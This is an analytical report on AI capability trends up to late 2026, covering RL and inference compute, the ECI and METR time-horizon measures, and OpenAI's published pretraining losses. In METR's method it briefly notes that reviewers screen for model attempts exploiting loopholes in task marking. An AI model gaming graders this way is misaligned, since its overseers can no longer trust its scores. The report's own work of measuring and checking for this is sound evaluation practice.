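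xAI said as early as July 2025 that it had run Grok 4's reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. Developers seldom publish such figures, so it is uncertain how much compute others were using for reinforcement learning by late 2026. If gains depended mainly on multiplying that compute by ten every few months, they should have started to shrink by now.

Capability scores don't show this clearly. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026), the blogger nostalgebraist compared the ECI scores of each company's best models. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. Each company's progress was roughly steady before and after its one increase, so nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic got the same boost from reinforcement learning, only later.

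If so, the boost lasts longer than a simple catch-up in compute would suggest, since OpenAI's faster pace held well after the first tenfold increases. But it also means Anthropic's recent acceleration may not come from a second source of growth. The data are sparse and noisy, and others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI coding assistance.

Developers can also get more from the same compute by using better training methods or better training problems. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judge it plausible that post-training today's base models could be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They say it is unclear how much further post-training can go without better pretraining.

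Pretraining and post-training probably help each other. A better base model solves at least some of the harder problems, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, according to Mowshowitz, so its newest models don't show how far post-training could go alone. The fastest growth in reinforcement learning compute is probably over, at least at some companies, but there is no good evidence yet that its benefits have run out.

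### Whether progress depends on costlier inference

Reasoning models use much more compute per task than earlier models. If progress comes mainly from this extra compute, it will become less useful as the cost of running a model approaches the cost of paying a person to do the same task. A company can spread the one-off cost of training over all its users, but it pays for inference every time the model runs.

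Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that the cost of running a model should be measured against the cost of human labour for the same task. A model may cost more to run because it completes longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. Higher costs bring the economic limit on running models closer only if they rise relative to the cost of human labour.

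Suppose a model does a one-hour job for $3, and a person would charge $100. Its successor does a ten-hour job for $30, and a person would charge $1,000. The model still costs 3% as much as the person, and that share would stay the same however many times this step was repeated. If the successor cost $300 instead, the share would rise to 30%, and another step like that would make the model more expensive than a person.

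Redwood Research expects the cost of running a given model to rise in proportion to task length at first, then faster. Where answers are easy to check, the model may need eight times the compute to complete tasks twice as long, over a wide range of lengths. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from extending the range in which cost is proportional to length, rather than from spending more beyond it. Exceptions include the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its cost curves use invented numbers, so they illustrate the two kinds of progress but aren't evidence of which one took place.

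In METR's data on software tasks, successful attempts by leading models cost roughly 3% of what a person would on tasks that the model completes about half the time, and this share has not trended upward from one model to the next. With the budget limited to one thirty-second of the human cost, the length of tasks that models could complete grew almost as fast, still doubling about every three months. These costs are estimated from token counts and list prices, and models probably succeed most often on tasks that are cheap for them. However, there was also no clear upward trend when failed attempts were counted.

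On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores at a fixed cost improved only about half as fast as the best scores regardless of cost. The questions did not get longer, so the extra spending on them was inference scaling. Progress on short, hard questions has therefore depended much more on costlier inference than progress on long software tasks has.

### Falling prices

According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. The price halves every 3.8 months at the slowest rate and about every five weeks at the fastest. Over two years, the slowest rate would make a given capability 81 times cheaper and the fastest 810,000 times cheaper. The fastest rate is a poor basis for a two-year forecast, because yearly rates this high often come from short periods.

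Better chips explain only a small part of the decline in prices. Computing performance per dollar has recently improved by a factor of 1.49 a year, which on a logarithmic scale accounts for 18% of a ninefold annual fall in price and 6% of a 900-fold one. Most of the rest presumably comes from better software for running models, competition that cuts sellers' profits, and smaller models that match older, larger ones.

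These prices are for a level of performance that models have already reached. Someone who always uses the best model may pay more each year. If the price of a token falls tenfold but the newest model writes twenty times as many tokens per task, the task costs twice as much.

### The capacity to run agents

Agents place especially heavy demands on memory. To generate one token from a model with 37 billion active parameters at 8 bits each, an H100 takes about 11 milliseconds to read the parameters from memory and about 0.04 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Serving many users at once avoids most of this waste, because one reading of the parameters then produces a token for each user.

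But the chip also stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation, and users cannot share these. An agent that has worked for hours may have a very long record of code, documents and its own reasoning. Long records take more time to read and use more memory, so fewer agents can share a chip. More memory, faster memory and better links between chips can therefore increase the number of agents a data centre can run, even if its arithmetic speed stays the same.

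This probably explains the gap that Epoch AI found in November 2026 by combining its Inference Performance Index with chip sales. The capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

The number of tasks that can be completed also depends on how much work each one takes. If capacity grew 4.6-fold but the average task used three times as many tokens as the year before, only about 1.5 times as many tasks could be completed.

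Epoch AI thinks a shortage of inference capacity is likely soon if current trends continue, especially for agents with long records. Its worked example is serving Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model. A shortage would raise the price of the most capable models and move everyday users to smaller ones. These users would not necessarily lose capabilities, because small models are improving quickly.

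Reinforcement learning would compete for the same capacity, because much of its compute goes into generating attempts at tasks. When those are long agent tasks, faster memory and better links allow more attempts on the same number of chips. The compute available for such training could grow somewhat faster than chip sales suggest, as long as developers don't need the extra capacity to serve customers.

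## Benchmark indices and task length as measures of progress

Better chips, methods and training matter because they make models more capable, but no single benchmark can track capability for long. As Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, a benchmark can't separate a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%, or a good model from an excellent one if both score 100%. It is useful only for models that score between those extremes, and models now pass through that range quickly. Epoch AI addresses this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, while METR rates tasks by how long they take people.

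### How the ECI joins many benchmarks

The ECI uses item response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who took different exams. Each model has an ability, θ. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *b*, and a discrimination, *a*, which sets how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If *a* is large, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most questions to passing most of them. Solving for ability gives

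θ − *b* = ln(P / (1 − P)) / *a*

Suppose two benchmarks both have *a* = 0.1, and three models have these scores:

| Model | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark | Points above the easy benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 88% | no result | 20 |
| Y | no result | 50% | 20 |
| Z | 73% | 27% | 10 |

Z is 10 points above the easy benchmark and 10 points below the hard one, so the two benchmarks are 20 points apart. Y is level with the hard benchmark, which puts it 20 points above the easy one, the same as X. The method can compare X and Y even though they have no test in common.

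Nobody knows the difficulties or discriminations in advance, so a program fits them together with the abilities, choosing the values that best reproduce all the scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding 50 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every *a*. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

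Because the program fits all the results together, new results can change old scores. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, but slightly behind it in the data up to summer 2026. Small differences between models therefore mean little. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks or publish only their best results. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which helps with selective publication but not with training for the test. Anthropic has an internal index of the same kind, which appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

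### Fourteen points a year

The recent growth of 14 ECI points a year comes from reasoning models. Epoch AI puts the rate for models without reasoning at 6 points a year.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| GPT-4.5 (no reasoning) | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
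| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Reasoning models also brought a one-off jump in scores. o1-mini scored almost 7 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the previous leader, a gain that would have taken over a year at the old rate.

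Epoch AI had earlier estimated that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was public. It made that estimate by fitting a line with a bend to the record of best scores, without separating reasoning models from other models. Such a line can't jump, so it probably had to steepen early to reach the scores of the first reasoning models. Ivanov quotes a higher Epoch AI estimate of recent growth, 16.6 points a year. In Epoch AI's data, o3 is about 18 points ahead of GPT-4o, compared with 22 points on the AECI. The 18-point gap equals about 16 months of progress at 14 points a year, or 13 months at 16.6.

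### Measuring tasks in human working time

An ECI score means nothing by itself. METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it gets the figure:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.
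3. Each model attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run code and other tools. Reviewers look for attempts that exploited a loophole in the marking.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI's formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

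tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 would complete 26% of eight-hour tasks, and that its horizon at 99% success would be only about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

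The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on them, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

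METR measures a task's length by timing people who are new to the work. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner.

### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025, METR found that AI models' longest task horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

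METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows the doubling time on each set.

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 197 days grows 3.6-fold a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. The long-run figure hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the oldest models.

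The trend since 2023 became steeper mainly because the new tasks changed the estimates for existing models. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. METR concluded that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. Even on one set of tasks, the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is wide, at 107 to 161 days.

The new set also soon became too easy for the latest models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the tasks in it. With so few failures, the data can't show the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned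 that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using tasks that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase a year. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so "a week" is a rough figure.

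The new doubling time is a little longer than the 89 days METR gave in January, but this isn't good evidence of a slowdown because the tasks and the models had both changed. Some press reports give the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months. The original trend was seven months, and the four-month figure probably comes from the later estimate of 131 days. This error makes the recent change look smaller than it was.

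### Eight curves and four measures

A trend can look steeper at the end by chance. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had really accelerated, using the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs.

Epoch AI compared eight curves on each measure. Three were a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and a line that could bend once. The other five grew steeper over time, ranging from a slight logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

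To choose between the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early data and measured how well it predicted scores over the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the test. A curve that overfits past scores does badly on this test.

Progress had clearly sped up on the ECI, the METR horizon and the mathematics index. The best predictions came from fitting separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. A year earlier, METR had found that a steady exponential fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 better than a hyperbola.

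Two straight lines describe progress that sped up once and then continued at the new pace. But several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the test can't rule out that progress was still accelerating. The conclusion that progress sped up at all is firmer, because it held when Epoch AI used every major release instead of only the record-setters, and when it corrected for companies releasing models more often.

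WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers have been training them. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. The exception is still a reason for caution, because the other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement among three unrelated measures would be.

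### The dispute over units

Since 2024 the ECI has risen in a nearly straight line, while time horizons have grown exponentially. The two measures mostly show the same progress on different scales. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months.

The measured size of an advance depends on the scale. The time horizon rose from 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If every added hour counts as equal progress, that gain exceeds all previous progress in AI. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Opus 4.5, a gain that takes about four months at the usual rate.

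Epoch AI replies that ECI scores are meaningful in comparison with one another, and that in theory a step from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this equivalence depends on fitting a logistic curve to the benchmark scores. Another S-shaped curve might fit about as well, and it would stretch some gaps between ECI scores and shrink others. The method also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark. These choices rarely change which model ranks higher, but they do affect how much better it appears and, to some extent, any claim that progress has sped up.

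Hours have a practical meaning that ECI points lack, because an employer can compare them with wages. But they measure difficulty for AI unevenly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

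Doubling the time horizon demands more when tasks are longer, which makes the recent acceleration more significant. On METR's estimates, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 23 months, doubling every 5.7 months, and much of that growth was in the range where doublings are easier. It then grew to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in less than a year, doubling about every 3.2 months. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its confidence interval, the later doublings were faster than the earlier ones.

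### Timing people on long tasks

Measuring how long people take to complete a week-long task is expensive. If two people each spend 40 hours on it at $100 an hour, timing one task costs $8,000 and timing a hundred costs $800,000, not counting pay for anyone who gives up. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, many academics were shocked in 2024 that the GPQA science questions had cost around $100,000 in total. In March 2026, Cotra doubted that METR could keep producing software tasks hard enough to measure the models of late 2026.

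In its January 2026 suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also ignores failed human attempts, and counting them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

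The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so are all the horizons, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. The trend can change only if that factor varies with task length. For example, METR might have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test. Guessed times for long tasks could introduce a similar error. If they were all twice the true time, the latest horizons would be up to twice their true values, a difference of at most one doubling, or less than four months of progress.

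### Real work and judgment

Reliance on code and mathematics is the more serious problem, because most work can't be graded automatically. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Models also do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of only running tests.

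In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the two companies. The horizon at 80% success, meaning the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Converting the same models' ECI scores into METR horizons gives around nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

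The larger numbers are conversions from another index, not METR measurements, so the conversion may explain some of the gap. Some real assignments may also be impossible to complete as given, an objection that Naam discusses. If a tenth were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a curve as steep as GPT-5's, that alone would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.3. To explain a 33-fold gap, almost 19% of the assignments would have to be impossible, which seems high.

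Most of the gap is therefore probably real, and it is within the range METR expected across different kinds of work. Naam's further claim, that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than the charts suggest, would matter more for forecasts. But it relies on OpenAI's data from June to October 2026, which is too short a period to establish a rate.

METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

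Models improved somewhat on the design task. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Both tasks bear on whether AI can take over AI research, where somebody has to decide what is worth testing before there is anything to grade. But METR has only a few such tasks, and ratings like these are not on a numerical scale, so they cannot be used to estimate a doubling time. Judgment may be improving as fast as programming from a lower level, or much more slowly, and the present data are not enough to tell which.

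## The faster fall in pretraining loss during 2026

Pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 than in the three years before. Loss can track models that have outgrown their benchmarks, since nobody has to write or grade new tasks for it. Until recently outsiders could measure it only on open models, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki admitted that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

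### OpenAI's 13 models

OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code. The losses are in natural-log units, according to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), so *e* raised to the power of the loss is the perplexity. 1 divided by the perplexity is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave the correct token.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main losses. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, describes the abilities that Pachocki links to GPT-4's level and to losses below 0.8.

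| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4; step-by-step reasoning becomes productive |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Further transformative abilities (expected) |

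The improvement from 37% to 47% is probably more significant than it sounds. Most tokens in a program are routine, and even GPT-3.5 must have predicted those well, so most of the gain probably came on the harder ones.

Pachocki matched abilities to loss levels after the fact, using one company's models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss. Reaching a given loss also does not guarantee an ability. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 was far more capable.

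The decline was also uneven. Loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved for almost three years, apart from GPT-4.5, which reached 0.876. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, only matched GPT-4.5, but GPT-6.2's loss was far lower by November, and an unreleased internal model's was lower still.

### METR's two lines

Cotra and Denain excluded the internal model and fitted two connected straight lines to pretraining loss over time. In the best fit, the lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, loss falls by 0.12 in nine months, more than the 0.07 it falls in three years at the earlier rate.

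The ratio between the two slopes is much less certain than the change of direction. According to Techkoll, METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The uncertainty comes mainly from the first slope. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was larger than the first line's total decline over three years, so a fit that began with GPT-4 would be almost flat, and dividing by a slope close to zero could give nearly any ratio. The increase in the yearly fall, about 0.13, is a safer figure to use.

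Few of the points are fully independent. GPT-4o and o1, for example, have the same loss to three decimal places and probably share a base model. A two-line fit has to estimate four numbers (a starting level, two slopes and a date) from this small set of points.

### What steady growth would produce

Loss normally falls as a power law in compute, which Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With the exponent of 0.18 from the corrected Chinchilla fit, each fivefold increase in compute removes a quarter of the loss above the floor, the level that no model can get below. If compute grows fivefold every year and the loss starts 0.40 above the floor, it falls like this:

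| Year | Loss above the floor | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Steady exponential growth in compute should therefore make each year's fall in loss smaller than the last. Even for loss to fall by the same amount each year, compute would need to grow by a larger factor every year. The fall in OpenAI's loss sped up.

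The law also gives a rough estimate of how fast effective compute must have grown to produce METR's two slopes. The next table assumes a loss of 0.90 at the break and keeps the exponent of 0.18. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for this sample of code, so the table shows results for four possible values.

| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute, three years before the break | Yearly growth, first year after the break |
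|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.6 | 1.4 times | 59 times |

The usual estimate for the frontier is growth of about 15 times a year. Unless the floor is high, growth after the break was close to that rate or below it, and growth in the years before was remarkably slow.

The exponent comes from much smaller models trained on general text, so the right-hand column could be badly wrong. If the true exponent for OpenAI's code were half as large, we would have to square every growth factor in the table, turning 5.3 into 28 and 16 into about 240. Growth before 2026 would still be slow, since squaring 1.4 gives only 2, so any explanation has to account for both the slow growth and the later acceleration.

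### Held-up research and spare compute

gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that a backlog of research could account for most of the break. gw calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud arrived around March 2026, close to the time of METR's break. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

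In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the methods it had accumulated, and then used its spare computing power for a few larger runs in quick succession. This is consistent with the dates, since about five or six months separate Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders think the largest runs take three or four months. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but treats it as the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out.

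GPT-4.5 provides some support. By the power law above, its roughly tenfold scale-up should have removed a third of the loss above the floor. Even with a floor as high as 0.6, loss should have fallen by 0.10 from GPT-4o, but it fell by 0.028. Perhaps the run went badly, as gw's account would suggest. Or perhaps loss on this code responds much less to compute than the exponent implies. In that case the later fall would have taken an enormous increase in compute, which makes it harder to explain.

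Training runs had a lot of compute growth to catch up with. By OpenAI's figures, the power capacity of its data centres grew about threefold a year in 2024 and 2025, or 9.5-fold overall. If its largest successful run had stayed the same size over those two years and then grown by that factor, the loss above the floor would fall by a third under the scaling law. With a floor of 0.5, the loss would drop from 0.90 to 0.77, about as much as in ten months at METR's steeper slope. Better chips and two years of better methods would lower the loss further.

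The two halves of this explanation are hard to separate because some methods hardly help until a run is large, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company that collects such methods for two years without a successful large run gets their benefit all at once when one finally succeeds.

Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. If the 2026 models lay on the old scaling curve, more compute would explain the fall, and if they lay well below it, changes in methods or data would. OpenAI has not published the training compute.

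### AI-assisted research

The timing only partly supports AI assistance as an explanation. If Spud appeared in March and took three or four months to train, its training began around the end of 2025. Most of its methods were developed before then, when AI agents were less useful.

But the dates suggest that Spud was the base of GPT-5.5, whose loss was no lower than GPT-4.5's. Most of the fall would then have come later, in runs that began in the spring or summer of 2026, when AI was doing much more of the work. But gw attributes those same runs to spare compute, so their dates don't favour either explanation.

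The next few models should give better evidence about the cause. A company can use up a backlog only once, so if gw is right, the decline in loss should soon slow. If faster research is the main cause, the decline should continue at the same pace or speed up, as Pachocki seems to expect when he calls an avalanche of pretraining advances conceivable as soon as 2027. At a decline of 0.156 a year, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months.

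### Code, tokens and leaks

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how the loss was measured. One such criticism, which Ivanov explains, is that recent models train with more emphasis on code, and OpenAI measured the loss on code. If OpenAI only moved compute from encyclopaedia articles to code, the curve would fall faster without any general improvement. Raschka, who thinks pretraining is still making progress, names the share of code in the training mix as one source of gains.

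In Ivanov's open-weight models, losses on web text, code and miscellaneous material (three datasets each) correlated strongly with one another, so Ivanov concludes that the emphasis on code doesn't matter much.

This is only partly reassuring. The study covered models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and over such a range large models will have lower losses than small ones on almost any text, so a strong correlation across them doesn't show that one developer's successive models improved equally on code and prose. Losses on single datasets also agreed less well than losses on the collections, and OpenAI's code is a single source. The advantage of Magic's models over Nvidia's was three times as large on code as on mathematics, so a developer's choices can favour one kind of text. Ord's objection could well explain part of the fall, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, given the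 results in mathematics that accompanied the lower losses.

The change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, affects the early slope. OpenAI used a tokenizer called cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a larger one, o200k, for GPT-4o. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published series may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an equally good model gets a higher loss per token. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a reported loss of 0.90 would be equivalent to 0.86 on the old ones. The decline before 2026 would then be about 0.036 a year instead of 0.022, and the later decline would be only about four times as fast. Because the tokenizer had changed by 2024, the change could exaggerate a break in 2026 but couldn't produce one.

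A leak of test code into the training data could distort the results more. OpenAI meant to keep the test code out, but programmers often copy and adapt code, so near-duplicates may have been included. A model's loss on text it has memorised is close to zero. For memorisation alone to lower the average from 0.90 to 0.76, the newer models would have had to memorise about a sixth of the sample, which seems a lot given that OpenAI was trying to prevent it.

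OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample is small. Every model is tested on the same text, so chance differences between samples cancel out, but a small sample may still be unrepresentative of programming in general. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but accepts that it could be.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's figures are a partial check, because they come from a different company and a different set of text. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published them on 4 December 2026, and METR then updated its November analysis. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's.

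METR thinks part of the difference may lie in the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept declining. As gw's explanation would lead us to expect, the break is sharp for OpenAI, which had stalled, and mild for Anthropic. The companies used different datasets, so comparing the levels of the two curves would be meaningless, and even comparing their slopes is risky.

A stall at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss began falling faster. Both companies had much more computing power by 2026, and both were using AI heavily in their own research. If the acceleration at Anthropic is real, one of these changes probably caused it and presumably contributed at OpenAI too, though its effect could be considerably smaller than a factor of seven.

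### No matching break in capability

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), which appears in Kinniment and colleagues, shows a break in trend in early 2026. If better prediction makes a better model, capability scores should have risen faster when the loss began to fall faster.

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on the ECI, with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add 56 points a year. That is more than three times the ECI's recent pace, even on the higher of Epoch AI's estimates, the 16.6 points a year that Ivanov quotes.

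Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation in a note on 5 December, a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. According to Techkoll, they suggest that models differ both in how well their base models predict text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Benchmarks in the ECI and MCI let models write at length, so both abilities raise the score. Only the base model's ability to predict text affects the loss, since writing out a chain of thought does not improve it.

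On this account, the balance between gains from lower pretraining loss and gains from longer reasoning has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. In late 2024 and 2025, the company taught its models to reason at length, and scores rose quickly even though pretraining loss stayed flat. In 2026 the loss fell. If the gains from longer reasoning slowed at the same time, the overall score could have kept rising at much the same rate.

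The first half of that explanation is well supported. Epoch AI found that capability growth sped up when reasoning models arrived, in the same few months that developers increased reinforcement learning and inference compute. The second half is more speculative, because it requires one source of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up. Comparing models from before and after February 2026 at a fixed number of output tokens would test it.

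One simpler possible explanation is that post-training a new base model takes time, and developers may not yet have got the most out of the better ones. In that case the scores will catch up later. Another is that the trend may not show what happened at OpenAI, because it follows the best scores from any company and Anthropic is ahead. nostalgebraist makes this point about an earlier period, when the frontier accelerated because OpenAI did.

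A doubling of the ECI's growth rate would probably have shown up by November, but chance could have hidden a 50% increase. In the nine months after the break, the ECI would have risen about 12 points at 16.6 a year, 19 at one and a half times that pace and 25 at double. Individual scores have 90% intervals of roughly 3 points either way.

### Loss as a basis for limits

OpenAI published its losses partly to support Pachocki's proposal that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A company would commit not to go below a given loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Abu-Fadel points out that the proposal doesn't specify the loss, the milestone or who would check compliance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the post, but the proposal isn't company policy.

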